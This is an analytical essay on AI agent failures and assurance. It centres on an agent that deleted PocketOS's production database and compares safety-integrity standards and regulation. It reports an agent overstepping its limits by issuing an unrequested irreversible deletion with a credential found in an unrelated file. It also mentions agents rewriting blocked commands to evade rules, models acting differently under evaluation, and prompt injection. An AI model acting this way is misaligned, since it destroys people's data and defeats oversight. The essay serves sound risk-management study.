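# Matching assurance evidence to the consequences of AI agent failure

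## What an AI agent can damage and what counts as assurance

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are pieces of software that read or change things outside the conversation. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, issue refunds and manage servers. An agent can mistakenly delete a file or pay the wrong account with no person in between, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it.

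Assurance is the work of building justified confidence that a system will do what its owners claim and stay within the limits they set. The practice is much older than AI. Industrial standards use four grades, called safety integrity levels, to specify how much a safety function must reduce risk. Agents need assurance whenever someone proposes to give them a password, a payment account or control of a server. How much they need depends heavily on what they can access.

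### How a tool call becomes an effect

A language model produces text. To turn one into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the form its inputs must take. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as the name of a delete tool and the path of a file, a separate program reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. This loop repeats until the model outputs an answer instead of another request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own," and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop.

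Ordinary software can always refuse a model's request before it takes effect. The model receives only a tool's description and the results the tool returns. If neither makes clear whether a delete tool acts on a scratch folder or on a company's live records, the model's output is based on a guess.

When an AI agent requests the deletion of a storage disk in a sandbox, an isolated environment with throwaway data and no access to outside systems, it destroys a copy that nobody needs. If the agent has a production credential, meaning a key that the live service accepts, the same model making the same request, word for word, destroys the data on which the business runs. Giving the agent a command shell, a tool that runs any command typed into it, increases the possible damage further, because the agent can then read every file the shell can read, including files where people have left keys.

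### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental firms, lost its database in this way on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the AI code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Crane described the loss on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Three days later, Abdelwahab gave the cloud provider Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. These first-hand accounts are more reliable than the press coverage. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, includes useful statements from both sides but at one point wrongly calls Cursor a Railway product.

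The agent was working on a routine task in staging, the copy of a service where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a customer's data. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to a service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave authority over everything in the account. The agent sent Railway a single command and, in nine seconds, deleted the volume that held the production database.

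Railway stored the volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to have been deleted too. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old, and PocketOS restored from that. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

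On Sunday Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and both men later said publicly that the data were back within 30 minutes. Abdelwahab explains that Railway had kept separate off-site copies for disasters, but the deletion had spread through its records and made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

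PocketOS was also fortunate in what the agent deleted. Another customer, who had wiped data inside a live database, asked for the same kind of recovery in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone replied that the two situations were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps snapshots for that kind of event. If the agent had emptied the tables and left the volume in place, the outcome might have been worse.

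### What the model did and what the permissions allowed

The model was partly at fault. It relied on an unverified assumption that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, used a credential meant for something else, and issued an irreversible command that no one had requested.

Crane gives too much weight to the agent's written "confession", which listed the rules it said it had broken. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier action, the model writes a plausible explanation that may not match what caused the action. One of the quoted rules also forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume clearly violates the spirit of that rule, but not its wording.

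The other causes concerned access. The agent could read a file that its task did not require, and the token in that file gave access to the whole account. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, carried out the deletion immediately and without confirmation, although the same action on Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. If the agent had been unable to read the token, or if the token had been valid only for staging, the same model output would have ended in an error message. If the API had offered the same 48-hour window, the deletion could have been undone. Railway has since extended the window to its API.

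Crane writes that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a single workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that Railway's token screen did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited by where they work, and he mentions none limited to one kind of operation, such as editing domains. A production token made for the same domain work might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume. Security engineers call the missing principle least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs.

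A better model might not have prevented this, since Crane was already using what he regarded as the best on the market. Three months later, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a production environment for a test environment and destroyed a database, only part of which was saved by backups. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes an agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody writes up the sessions in which nothing happened, but they show that a newer model with broad access can still do this kind of damage.

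### The terms

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far untested method for deciding when to authorise AI systems, distinguishes failure from harm, which people often treat as the same thing. The distinction is worth adopting. A *failure* is behaviour that breaks a stated requirement on the system, such as the unrequested delete command at PocketOS. A *harm* is damage to somebody or something that matters, such as the rental firms' lost bookings. Software can contain a failure before any harm follows, and harm can occur without a failure, as when an agent correctly carries out a fraudster's instructions.

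*Inherent risk* is the risk before any safeguards are counted. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines it as the risk an organisation faces when management has taken no focused action to change it. An agent that can use an account-wide token carries an inherent risk of total data loss, however many backups exist. *Residual risk* is what remains once safeguards are in place, and for agents it makes sense to count only tested safeguards. If PocketOS had tested a 48-hour undo window and found that it worked, the residual risk would include a deletion that nobody notices for two days.

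Srivastava insists that a possible consequence must be rated in its inherent form, with no reduction because a control exists. Otherwise, an untested backup could lower the rating and, with it, the amount of testing that anyone demanded of the backup.

NIST defines *assurance evidence* as the information that substantiates decisions about assurance, trustworthiness and risk. For an agent, this means tests, analyses, reviews and operating records that support a stated claim. One example would be a trial log showing that Railway refused the delete command when an engineer sent it with the agent's own token.

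A *prompt-based safeguard* is a rule in the text that the model reads, like the line about git commands, and it works only if the model follows it. An *enforced control* is a limit that software or permissions outside the model apply whatever the model outputs, like a token that the production service rejects. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, makes the same distinction. The program enforces permission rules, while written instructions shape only what the model tries to do. Slides from a UT Austin course describe the boundary around an agent as one that holds "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing", as the agent at PocketOS was.

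Prompt rules may still be worth having, since they can reduce how often a model attempts something foolish. An enforced control can also be incomplete, because the software applies the rule only as written. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against commands beginning with "git push" does not catch the same push written as "git -C . push", though the rule's author probably meant to block both.

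### Why a model's benchmark score is not evidence about the system

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which developers score and compare models. A good score is informative about the model, but companies deploy a *configured system*, which is the model together with its prompt, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. In Srivastava's example, a model scores well and then receives a tool that moves money, a source of documents that may contain untrusted text, an approval step where reviewers approve requests without scrutiny, and a monitor that nobody is responsible for. The benchmark included none of these. Untrusted text can lead to prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats words in a document or web page as an instruction. A benchmark that contains no hostile documents cannot show how the system handles them.

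Srivastava breaks down the expected loss from one kind of failure, for each use of the system, in a way that makes the gap visible:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

All three terms depend on the configured system. A benchmark helps estimate only the first, and only to the extent that its tasks and set-up resemble the real ones. It doesn't measure whether anything will stop a failure or how much damage an unstopped failure would do.

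In an invented example, an agent wrongly tries to delete a database once in 10,000 tasks, nothing blocks the deletion, and each loss costs $50,000. The expected loss from these deletions is $5 a task, or $5,000 a month at a thousand tasks a month. A new model that errs half as often would cut that monthly loss to $2,500. Keeping the old model but adding an undo window that reverses nine in ten deletions would cut it to $500. Running the old model in a sandbox with nothing of value inside would cut it to zero. The benchmark would measure only the improvement from the new model. Srivastava cautions that the formula is not a forecasting tool, and that harms without a natural unit, such as damage to trust, need separate judgement.

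Even a test of a whole system applies only to the system tested. When Crane told Railway what had happened, Cooper replied that it should not have been possible and said, "We have evals for this." The evaluations that Abdelwahab's post describes cover Railway's own assistant, which works through a fixed set of tools and stages every destructive change for a person to review. If Cooper meant those tests, they may have been sound, but they did not cover Cursor's agent, which had a raw token and an old API endpoint that lacked the delay.

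The relevant evidence would have had to come from the system that failed, which was the coding agent on Crane's machine, with the files it could read and the token in one of them. An hour spent checking what that token could do would have been more useful than any leaderboard. Before anyone grants an agent this kind of access, what must be shown about its particular configuration? Who should show it, given that the system's builders will be inclined to think it sound? And how convincing must the evidence be when a failure could lose one company an afternoon and another three months of its customers' bookings?

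## How engineering and security standards tie evidence to consequences

Engineers who build chemical plants, aircraft and cars have argued over these questions for decades and written their answers into standards. The details differ considerably, but under most of these standards, people first rate how bad a failure would be, and that rating determines how much evidence they must provide and who must check it.

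IEC 61508 is the most general of these standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for any industry that relies on electrical or programmable equipment to prevent accidents, and the standards for railways, process plants and cars are based on it. The current edition dates from 2010 but should be replaced soon, as voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

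### A SIL grades a safety function

*Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) explains the model behind the standard. Engineers list the hazards that a plant and its control system together pose, estimate the risk of each, and compare it with the risk the owner will tolerate. Where the risk is too high and redesign will not lower it, they add a safety function, such as a shut-off valve that closes when the pressure in a vessel passes a limit. The specification states what the function must do and how dependably it must do it, expressed as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

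A SIL therefore belongs to the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve that guards against one hazard in one plant. Suppliers still advertise "a SIL 3 pump", and Redmill objects because the same pump will face different hazards elsewhere. Under the committee draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), engineers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but that part gets no final SIL. A benchmark score quoted as proof that an agent is safe has the same defect as the pump's label, because the hazards depend on where the agent is used.

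IEC attaches two sets of numbers to the levels:

| SIL | Probability of failing when needed (needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often, or all the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The hourly figures are ten thousand times smaller because a year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10⁴. Nobody may claim a failure figure below the lower limits of the SIL 4 bands for a single system, because IEC regards those limits as the best that fairly complex equipment can currently achieve.

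To see how engineers arrive at a level, suppose that the pressure in a vessel would pass its safe limit 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and that the owner will tolerate a rupture 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years. Only the shut-off function stands between the two:

0.1 demands a year × P(failure on demand) = 0.00005 ruptures a year

P(failure on demand) = 0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

The function may fail once in 2,000 demands. That lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the function needs SIL 3.

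If the pressure instead passed the limit ten times a year, the valve would usually be needed before maintenance staff found a hidden fault in it, so nearly every dangerous fault would end in a rupture. The function's rate of dangerous failure would then have to be about as low as the tolerable rate of ruptures, which is 0.00005 a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, and that requires SIL 4. Only the demand rate has changed, and the vessel and the harm from a rupture are the same.

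Redmill's own worked example shows how easily this goes wrong. A plant fails dangerously 10⁻² times an hour, the owner tolerates 10⁻⁹, and Redmill concludes that a SIL 2 protection system with 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour is sufficient. But multiplying two hourly rates does not give an hourly rate. The answer holds only if somebody finds and repairs each fault in the protection system within about an hour, a condition Redmill doesn't mention.

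He does warn that the multiplication is valid only if the plant and its protection also fail independently, and he asks for "a very strong argument" that they do. If one pressure sensor feeds both the controller and the shut-off valve, its failure can cause the overpressure and disable the protection at the same time.

### Why software gets methods instead of a measured rate

Mechanical and electronic parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure and combine, whereas software faults are all systematic, which means they come from mistakes in specification or design. The same inputs in the same state will trigger such a fault in every copy of the software. Redmill points out that engineers cannot calculate a software system's reliability from the random failure rates of its components, and that testing alone would take impracticably long to give high confidence.

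IEC gets around this by using the SIL to set requirements for how people build the software. The standard's tables list techniques as recommended or highly recommended at each level. For example, tests that exercise every statement in the code are highly recommended from SIL 2, and tests of every branch from SIL 3. According to Redmill, SIL 1 already requires a quality system, repeatable and documented processes, thorough checking, and independent assessment. Each higher level adds to these requirements.

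Assessors must also be more independent at higher SILs. Under the 2010 edition, an independent person may assess a SIL 1 function, but a SIL 4 function requires an independent organisation. The third edition will add minimum levels of independence for verification, validation, audit and assessment.

IEC's draft acknowledges that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it allows a team that has met every requirement to claim that its function has achieved the target failure rate. The failure rate claimed for the software is therefore a convention. A buyer can infer from it how people built and checked the code, and those people hope that their process achieves the claimed rate.

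### Aircraft, cars and secure products

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, a standard for airborne software from the American body RTCA. Engineers rate the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft, and this rating determines the software's level, from A to E. Each level has a list of objectives, and someone other than the developer must verify some of them.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
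|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Most of the extra work comes between levels D and C. Level A, where a failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, adds only two objectives to level B's list, but the number that need an independent check rises by twelve. One of the two additions is a demanding form of test coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. RTCA also warns that a failure rate cannot be inferred from a software level.

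Carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* lists the next edition as a working draft in March 2026. Engineers score each hazard on severity (S1 to S3), exposure, or how often a car is in a situation where the fault would matter (E1 to E4), and controllability, or how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The sum of the three numbers determines the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. At 6 or below, ordinary quality management is enough. A steering column that locks at motorway speed scores 10 because it can kill (S3), drivers are on motorways every day (E4), and few could avoid the harm (C3). A fault that mattered only while someone was towing the car could be just as deadly but get a lower grade because the exposure is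 lower.

Controllability gives credit for a human who steps in. The car industry has given this credit since at least 1994, when the guideline that Redmill describes graded software solely by whether the occupants could still control the car, on the ground that the eventual accident was too speculative to rate. People can easily give too much credit, as Boeing did with MCAS, a function that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. It also let MCAS act on a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The mistake lay in the rating and the single-sensor design it was used to justify. Better testing of the code against its specification would not have helped much, because the code largely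 met it.

In security evaluations under the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), a developer writes a security target, which describes what the product protects, against what threats and under which assumptions. A laboratory then examines the product at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1 it mainly tests the functions. By EAL4 it also reads the design and some source code, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design. The laboratory must also imitate a stronger attacker at higher levels, from a basic one at EAL2 to a highly capable one at EAL6.

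An evaluation assurance level (EAL) records how rigorously a product was examined, but gives little indication of what a more rigorous evaluation, or one with a different target, would have found. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 and continued to need patches for serious security holes. The evaluation had used a profile that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent, an assumption that doesn't hold on the internet. No formula connects an EAL to the damage a breach would do. The customer or regulator has to make that connection, and a buyer who sees only the number "4" can't tell whether anyone did.

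### Does rigour buy a failure rate?

Most critics of integrity levels accept the idea of grading but object to the claims people make after applying it. Redmill cites Hamilton and Rees, who warn against the tempting argument that a system is SIL 3 because SIL 3 was required and the developer followed the SIL 3 process. Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls this circular. Engineers use a recommended process because they cannot measure the software's failure rate, and it isn't obvious that they can measure the process's success either.

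Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, has numbers. He sees no technical basis for the link between IEC's recommended techniques and its target rates, and he tests the link on anonymised data from a project that followed a SIL 1 process. The program had 200,000 lines of new code. The developers found 800 faults, of which 25 were dangerous, and the trend of discoveries suggested that one or two dangerous faults remained at release. Bishop then applies a worst-case bound that he and Bloomfield had derived:

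failure rate ≤ N ÷ (e × T)

Here N is the number of faults left, T is the number of hours of testing under realistic use, and e is about 2.718. The bound assumes that the pattern of use does not change and that developers fix each fault the first time it appears. After 1,060 hours of testing, the software should run for at least 2,880 hours between dangerous failures if it has one dangerous fault, or 1,440 hours if it has two. Both figures are well below the 100,000 hours required for SIL 1.

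A worst-case bound is pessimistic by design, and the system later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But even Bishop's most generous estimate, which rests on an assumption he calls unjustified, was 14,000 hours, about a seventh of what the lowest level requires. This is one project, though he says its data are fairly typical of SIL 1 work. He attributes part of the gap to the program's size. A given development method leaves a roughly constant number of faults per thousand lines, so a program of 10,000 lines might well have reached SIL 1 with the same methods. The IEC's recommendations for each level don't account for program size.

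Defenders have some good replies. Redmill answers the circular argument by restating it. A team that follows the process produces records, which an assessor examines to confirm that the team did what it said. This raises confidence without proving the failure rate. Bishop would keep the levels but repair them by setting targets for the number of dangerous faults left in the software, giving credit for diverse systems that mask each other's failures, and adding easier bands at the bottom for modest safety systems. His SIL 1 project still met its actual safety requirements because measures outside the software caught most of what could go wrong.

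RTCA's position seems the soundest. Assurance levels are a sensible way to decide how much checking to demand, but they don't reliably indicate how often a system will fail.

Redmill has other complaints that apply with little change to agents. People reuse a system because it had the right SIL in its last job, though a trivial difference in the new setting can make it dangerous. People also say that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". One British defence standard allowed such combinations under strict independence rules, but IEC 61508 as he describes it does not. A SIL also covers only some of the qualities that matter. For example, a high reliability grade would not have shown how slowly one air traffic control system he describes recovered from a crash. After a momentary loss of power, it took about an hour to restart, leaving controllers with an old radio system.

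Protection systems can also cause harm. A fire system that floods a crowded room with suppressant when there is no fire is itself a hazard, and Redmill notes that most advice on SILs omits this possibility. An automatic rollback of an agent's changes would warrant the same caution, since it might erase good data along with bad.

### AI inside a safety function

Functional safety standards mostly ignored AI until recently, and some banned it. The main attempt to change this is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024 that sorts AI components by how well engineers can assure them and by what they are used for. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

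Class I technology is AI that engineers can develop and review under the existing standards. The existing standards are not enough for Class II, but extra methods can fill the gap. No known methods can fill it for Class III. One component can mix classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

The other axis is use:

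| Usage level | Where the AI sits |
|---|---|
| A | In the safety-related system while it runs, either making decisions (A1) or only helping, for instance with diagnosis (A2) |
| B | Only in the development of that system (B1 and B2, split in the same way) |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Cut off from the safety function so that it has no effect on it, for instance in a sandbox |

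At level D, existing risk-reduction concepts apply to every class, but the report identifies no adequate set of methods for Class III technology at any other level. A large language model doing open-ended work is probably Class III. If so, the report leaves one defensible way to use it near something dangerous: build the safety function out of ordinary technology and keep the model separate from it.

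The old methods are inadequate partly because a trained model has no specification written in advance. The training data take its place, so an assessor cannot trace a behaviour back to a requirement. Safety measures inside the model also interfere with one another, so developers who add data to reduce one risk may undo their work on another, and they cannot test the two separately. In ordinary software, testers can choose tests efficiently because the structure of the code roughly follows the structure of the problem, but most trained models lack this correspondence. Conditions also drift away from those in the training data, and an attacker can craft inputs that produce wrong outputs even when the code works correctly.

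According to the report, a robust architecture is better than improving the model's quality alone. Engineers can keep a simple non-AI backup and switch to it when a monitor detects trouble, or surround the model with a supervisor that confines its outputs to a safe range. If the supervisor's limits are crude and tight, the system ends up behaving like the supervisor alone, and the AI adds nothing. If the monitor itself uses AI, its designers have to show that it is independent enough of the system it monitors.

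The technical report sets no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the functional safety standards. Part 2 will contain guidance. Part 3, with worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. IEC's 2025 draft of the new IEC 61508 covers Class I algorithms directly and Class II algorithms together with TS 22440. For Class III algorithms, its only provision is that engineers may apply SILs to the hardware that runs them.

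There is no settled view on how much to ask of modest systems. IEC 61508 excludes a system that can make a risk tolerable on its own with less than SIL 1 performance, and many agents will fall below that level. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list grants that some people would regulate systems below SIL 1 lightly, but worries about developers who put data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour". He would still ask them for managed requirements, controlled configurations and solid proof that the concept is valid.

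Carmakers have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes engineers keeping the ISO 26262 development cycle and allocating AI-related safety requirements to the AI system within the vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to the driver. An agent's owner will have the same problem. If a board accepts one serious data loss in ten years, someone still has to work out what to measure in a coding agent.

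*Taming Silent Failures*, a 2025 proposal, instead rests the safety case on a separate, verifiable monitor. It assumes that the AI component will sometimes fail without warning, and that the monitor will detect the failure and put the vehicle into a safe state. This follows the IEC model, with the AI treated as the plant. The monitor is easier to examine than the AI, but it still has to recognise the failures that matter. For agents specifically, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it, and suggests that these figures could feed a functional safety analysis. They could be used there to estimate how often the protection will have to work.

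### What carries over to agents

The practice of rating consequences first applies fully to AI agents. As far as the public accounts show, nobody at PocketOS had asked what the worst outcome of using the account-wide token could be. The answer was loss of the production database, whichever model was used, and an owner could have worked that out without running any tests.

Credit for separate protection also applies to agents. In IEC's terms, the agent is the control system and an enforced control is the safety function, so an owner who cannot vouch for a model can still make a case for the system around it. But Redmill's condition applies in full. PocketOS's ordinary backups sat inside the volume they were meant to protect, so multiplying the chance of a bad deletion by the chance of a failed restore would have given a worthless estimate of the risk.

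Independent checking also applies to AI agents, and DO-178C suggests using it where the consequences of failure are gravest. In those cases, an owner may gain more from having an outsider repeat the important tests than from asking the builders for additional ones. Having a second copy of the same model review the agent's work provides only weak independent evidence, because whatever misled the agent may also mislead the reviewer.

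Other parts of the tradition do not carry over to AI agents. A shut-off valve changes little in the six months after it passes its assessment, but an agent's behaviour may change because its provider updates the model, someone edits the prompt or adds a tool, or the documents it reads are different. Redmill aimed his warning about reuse at people moving a system into a new plant, but it also applies to an agent that stays where it was first deployed.

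An agent also lacks a fixed specification. An engineer can test whether a system meets the requirement "Close the valve above 10 bar", but "Fix the staging environment" leaves nearly everything open, including whether deleting a volume counts as a fix. Nobody can write a full specification for such a task, but people can write one for the limits around it. "No credential available to this agent can delete a production volume" is as testable as the valve requirement, which is a good reason to require the strictest evidence for limits like this.

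Demand rates are the main difficulty in applying the SIL table to AI agents. The hypothetical agent described earlier, which wrongly tried to delete a database once in 10,000 tasks, would make 1.2 attempts a year at a thousand tasks a month, already too many for IEC's low-demand column. At a hundred thousand tasks a month, it would make 120. Unlike pressure in a vessel, a model can also change its output in response to a control. When a command is blocked, it may well output a different one with the same effect, such as a rewritten git push that a rule against the usual one does not catch. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can raise the demand rate at will and can choose the rare situation that ISO 26262 would have discounted for low exposure.

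How much this matters depends on the control. A storage service that rejects every delete command from a given token works as well on the thousandth attempt as on the first, but a person who approves requests probably does not. ISO and IEC's example of usage level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act, and an agent that sends its approver two hundred requests a day fits that example. A failure probability measured during an afternoon with five requests does not apply at that volume.

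## What governments and AI developers ask for before an agent is deployed

There is plenty of official advice about giving an AI agent a production password, but almost no law. Legislators have mostly focused on which uses of AI threaten people's safety or rights, and which new models are dangerous enough to be a national concern. Guidance for agents is newer, most of it from 2026, and recommendations differ on how much to let an agent do.

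### Laws that grade the use or the model

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of the laws. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, by their capabilities. A system's risk depends largely on its purpose. The Act bans a few uses outright and lists others as high-risk, including some in education and employment. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before sale against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee it.

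Grading agents by purpose doesn't account for what they are able to do. An agent that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk even if it can only write to a spreadsheet. The agent at PocketOS was repairing a staging environment for car-rental software, which is probably not a high-risk use, but it could delete all of the company's data.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The maker of a recruiting agent, for example, doesn't need the Article 9 test results until 2 December 2027. Providers of systems that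 deal directly with people got no extra time for their transparency duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The maker of a customer-service agent must therefore already ensure that customers know they are dealing with a machine.

American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, set duties according to the developer and the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A small software firm that connects someone else's model to its own database has no duties under this law.

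### What a developer's safety framework covers

A frontier safety framework sets out what a developer will do if a model becomes dangerous. Many leading developers have published one to meet commitments they made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert meeting that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative convened to compare these frameworks. Most of the frameworks rely on capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. One such test measures how much a model improves people's ability to make dangerous biological agents, compared with a simple internet search.

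These tests are fairly easy to run, but they show only the minimum a model can do and can miss uneven skills. They also provide little information about the harm that would follow if the safeguards failed. Caputo and colleagues prefer to sort systems by expected harm, expressed as an X% chance of harm Y. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm and an 85% chance of relatively insignificant harm might both be acceptable, but if those chances rose to 5% and 95%, both might be unacceptable. If nobody can estimate these numbers, they recommend written scenarios, and they use capability alone only when scenarios are impossible too.

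They also propose a safety buffer, a margin that keeps a borderline system from being placed in too low a tier. The buffer should grow with measurement error and the severity of the tier, and anyone who wants to shrink it in a high tier should face a heavier burden of proof. Suppose a company draws the line between two tiers at a 1% yearly chance of serious data loss and estimates its agent's risk at 0.7%. A buffer of 0.2 percentage points brings the figure to 0.9%, which leaves the agent in the lower tier, but a buffer of 0.5 points brings it to 1.2% and moves the agent to the higher one. The company can then make the agent safer, or measure the risk more precisely and argue for a smaller buffer.

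The memo is about advanced models and the harm they could do to society, but the buffer would work just as well for a single company's agent. Developers' frameworks are less useful to a deployer. They help a developer decide whether to release a model, but the release doesn't show a deployer that it is safe to give the model a production credential. Claude Opus 4.6 was commercially available when it deleted PocketOS's database, and the loss of one firm's bookings is far smaller than the harms these frameworks are meant to prevent.

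### Six cyber agencies advise low-risk tasks only

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests checking first whether ordinary automation would do the job, or whether a low-value process could be dropped.

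The agencies sort the dangers into five groups:

| Risk group | What goes wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's rights |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure | A support agent keeps relying on permissions checked at start-up after an attacker has compromised one of its components |
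| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid reboots |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent's invented output becomes another agent's accepted fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and their scattered logs hide which one made the mistake |

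The groups overlap. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The agencies list this under behaviour, but they also explain that the agent could do it only because somebody had given it broad write access to the file system. An agent without permission to change the logs would have failed to delete them, however persuasive the insider was.

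The agencies' main reason for caution is that nobody can yet test agents well enough. Test results can shift with small changes in wording, vary between scenarios, and only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies conclude that these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. They add that a model may behave differently when it is being evaluated, which would undermine even a well-designed test. Until methods and standards mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

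Much of the rest of the guidance is hard to reconcile with this advice. The agencies recommend both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, and fresh credentials for high-impact ones. An organisation that kept its agents to low-risk tasks would seldom need these controls. The agencies also recommend widening an agent's access in phases as evaluations justify it. They acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, so they presumably expect some readers to ignore their main advice.

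The guidance does not define "low-risk". Operators are expected to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but the guidance does not specify whether to do this before or after accounting for safeguards. If "low-risk" refers to risk before safeguards (inherent risk), an agent should not handle payments at all. If it refers to the risk that remains after them (residual risk), a payment agent with a tight, tested spending limit might qualify. Because the guidance is not legally binding, readers can choose whichever meaning suits them.

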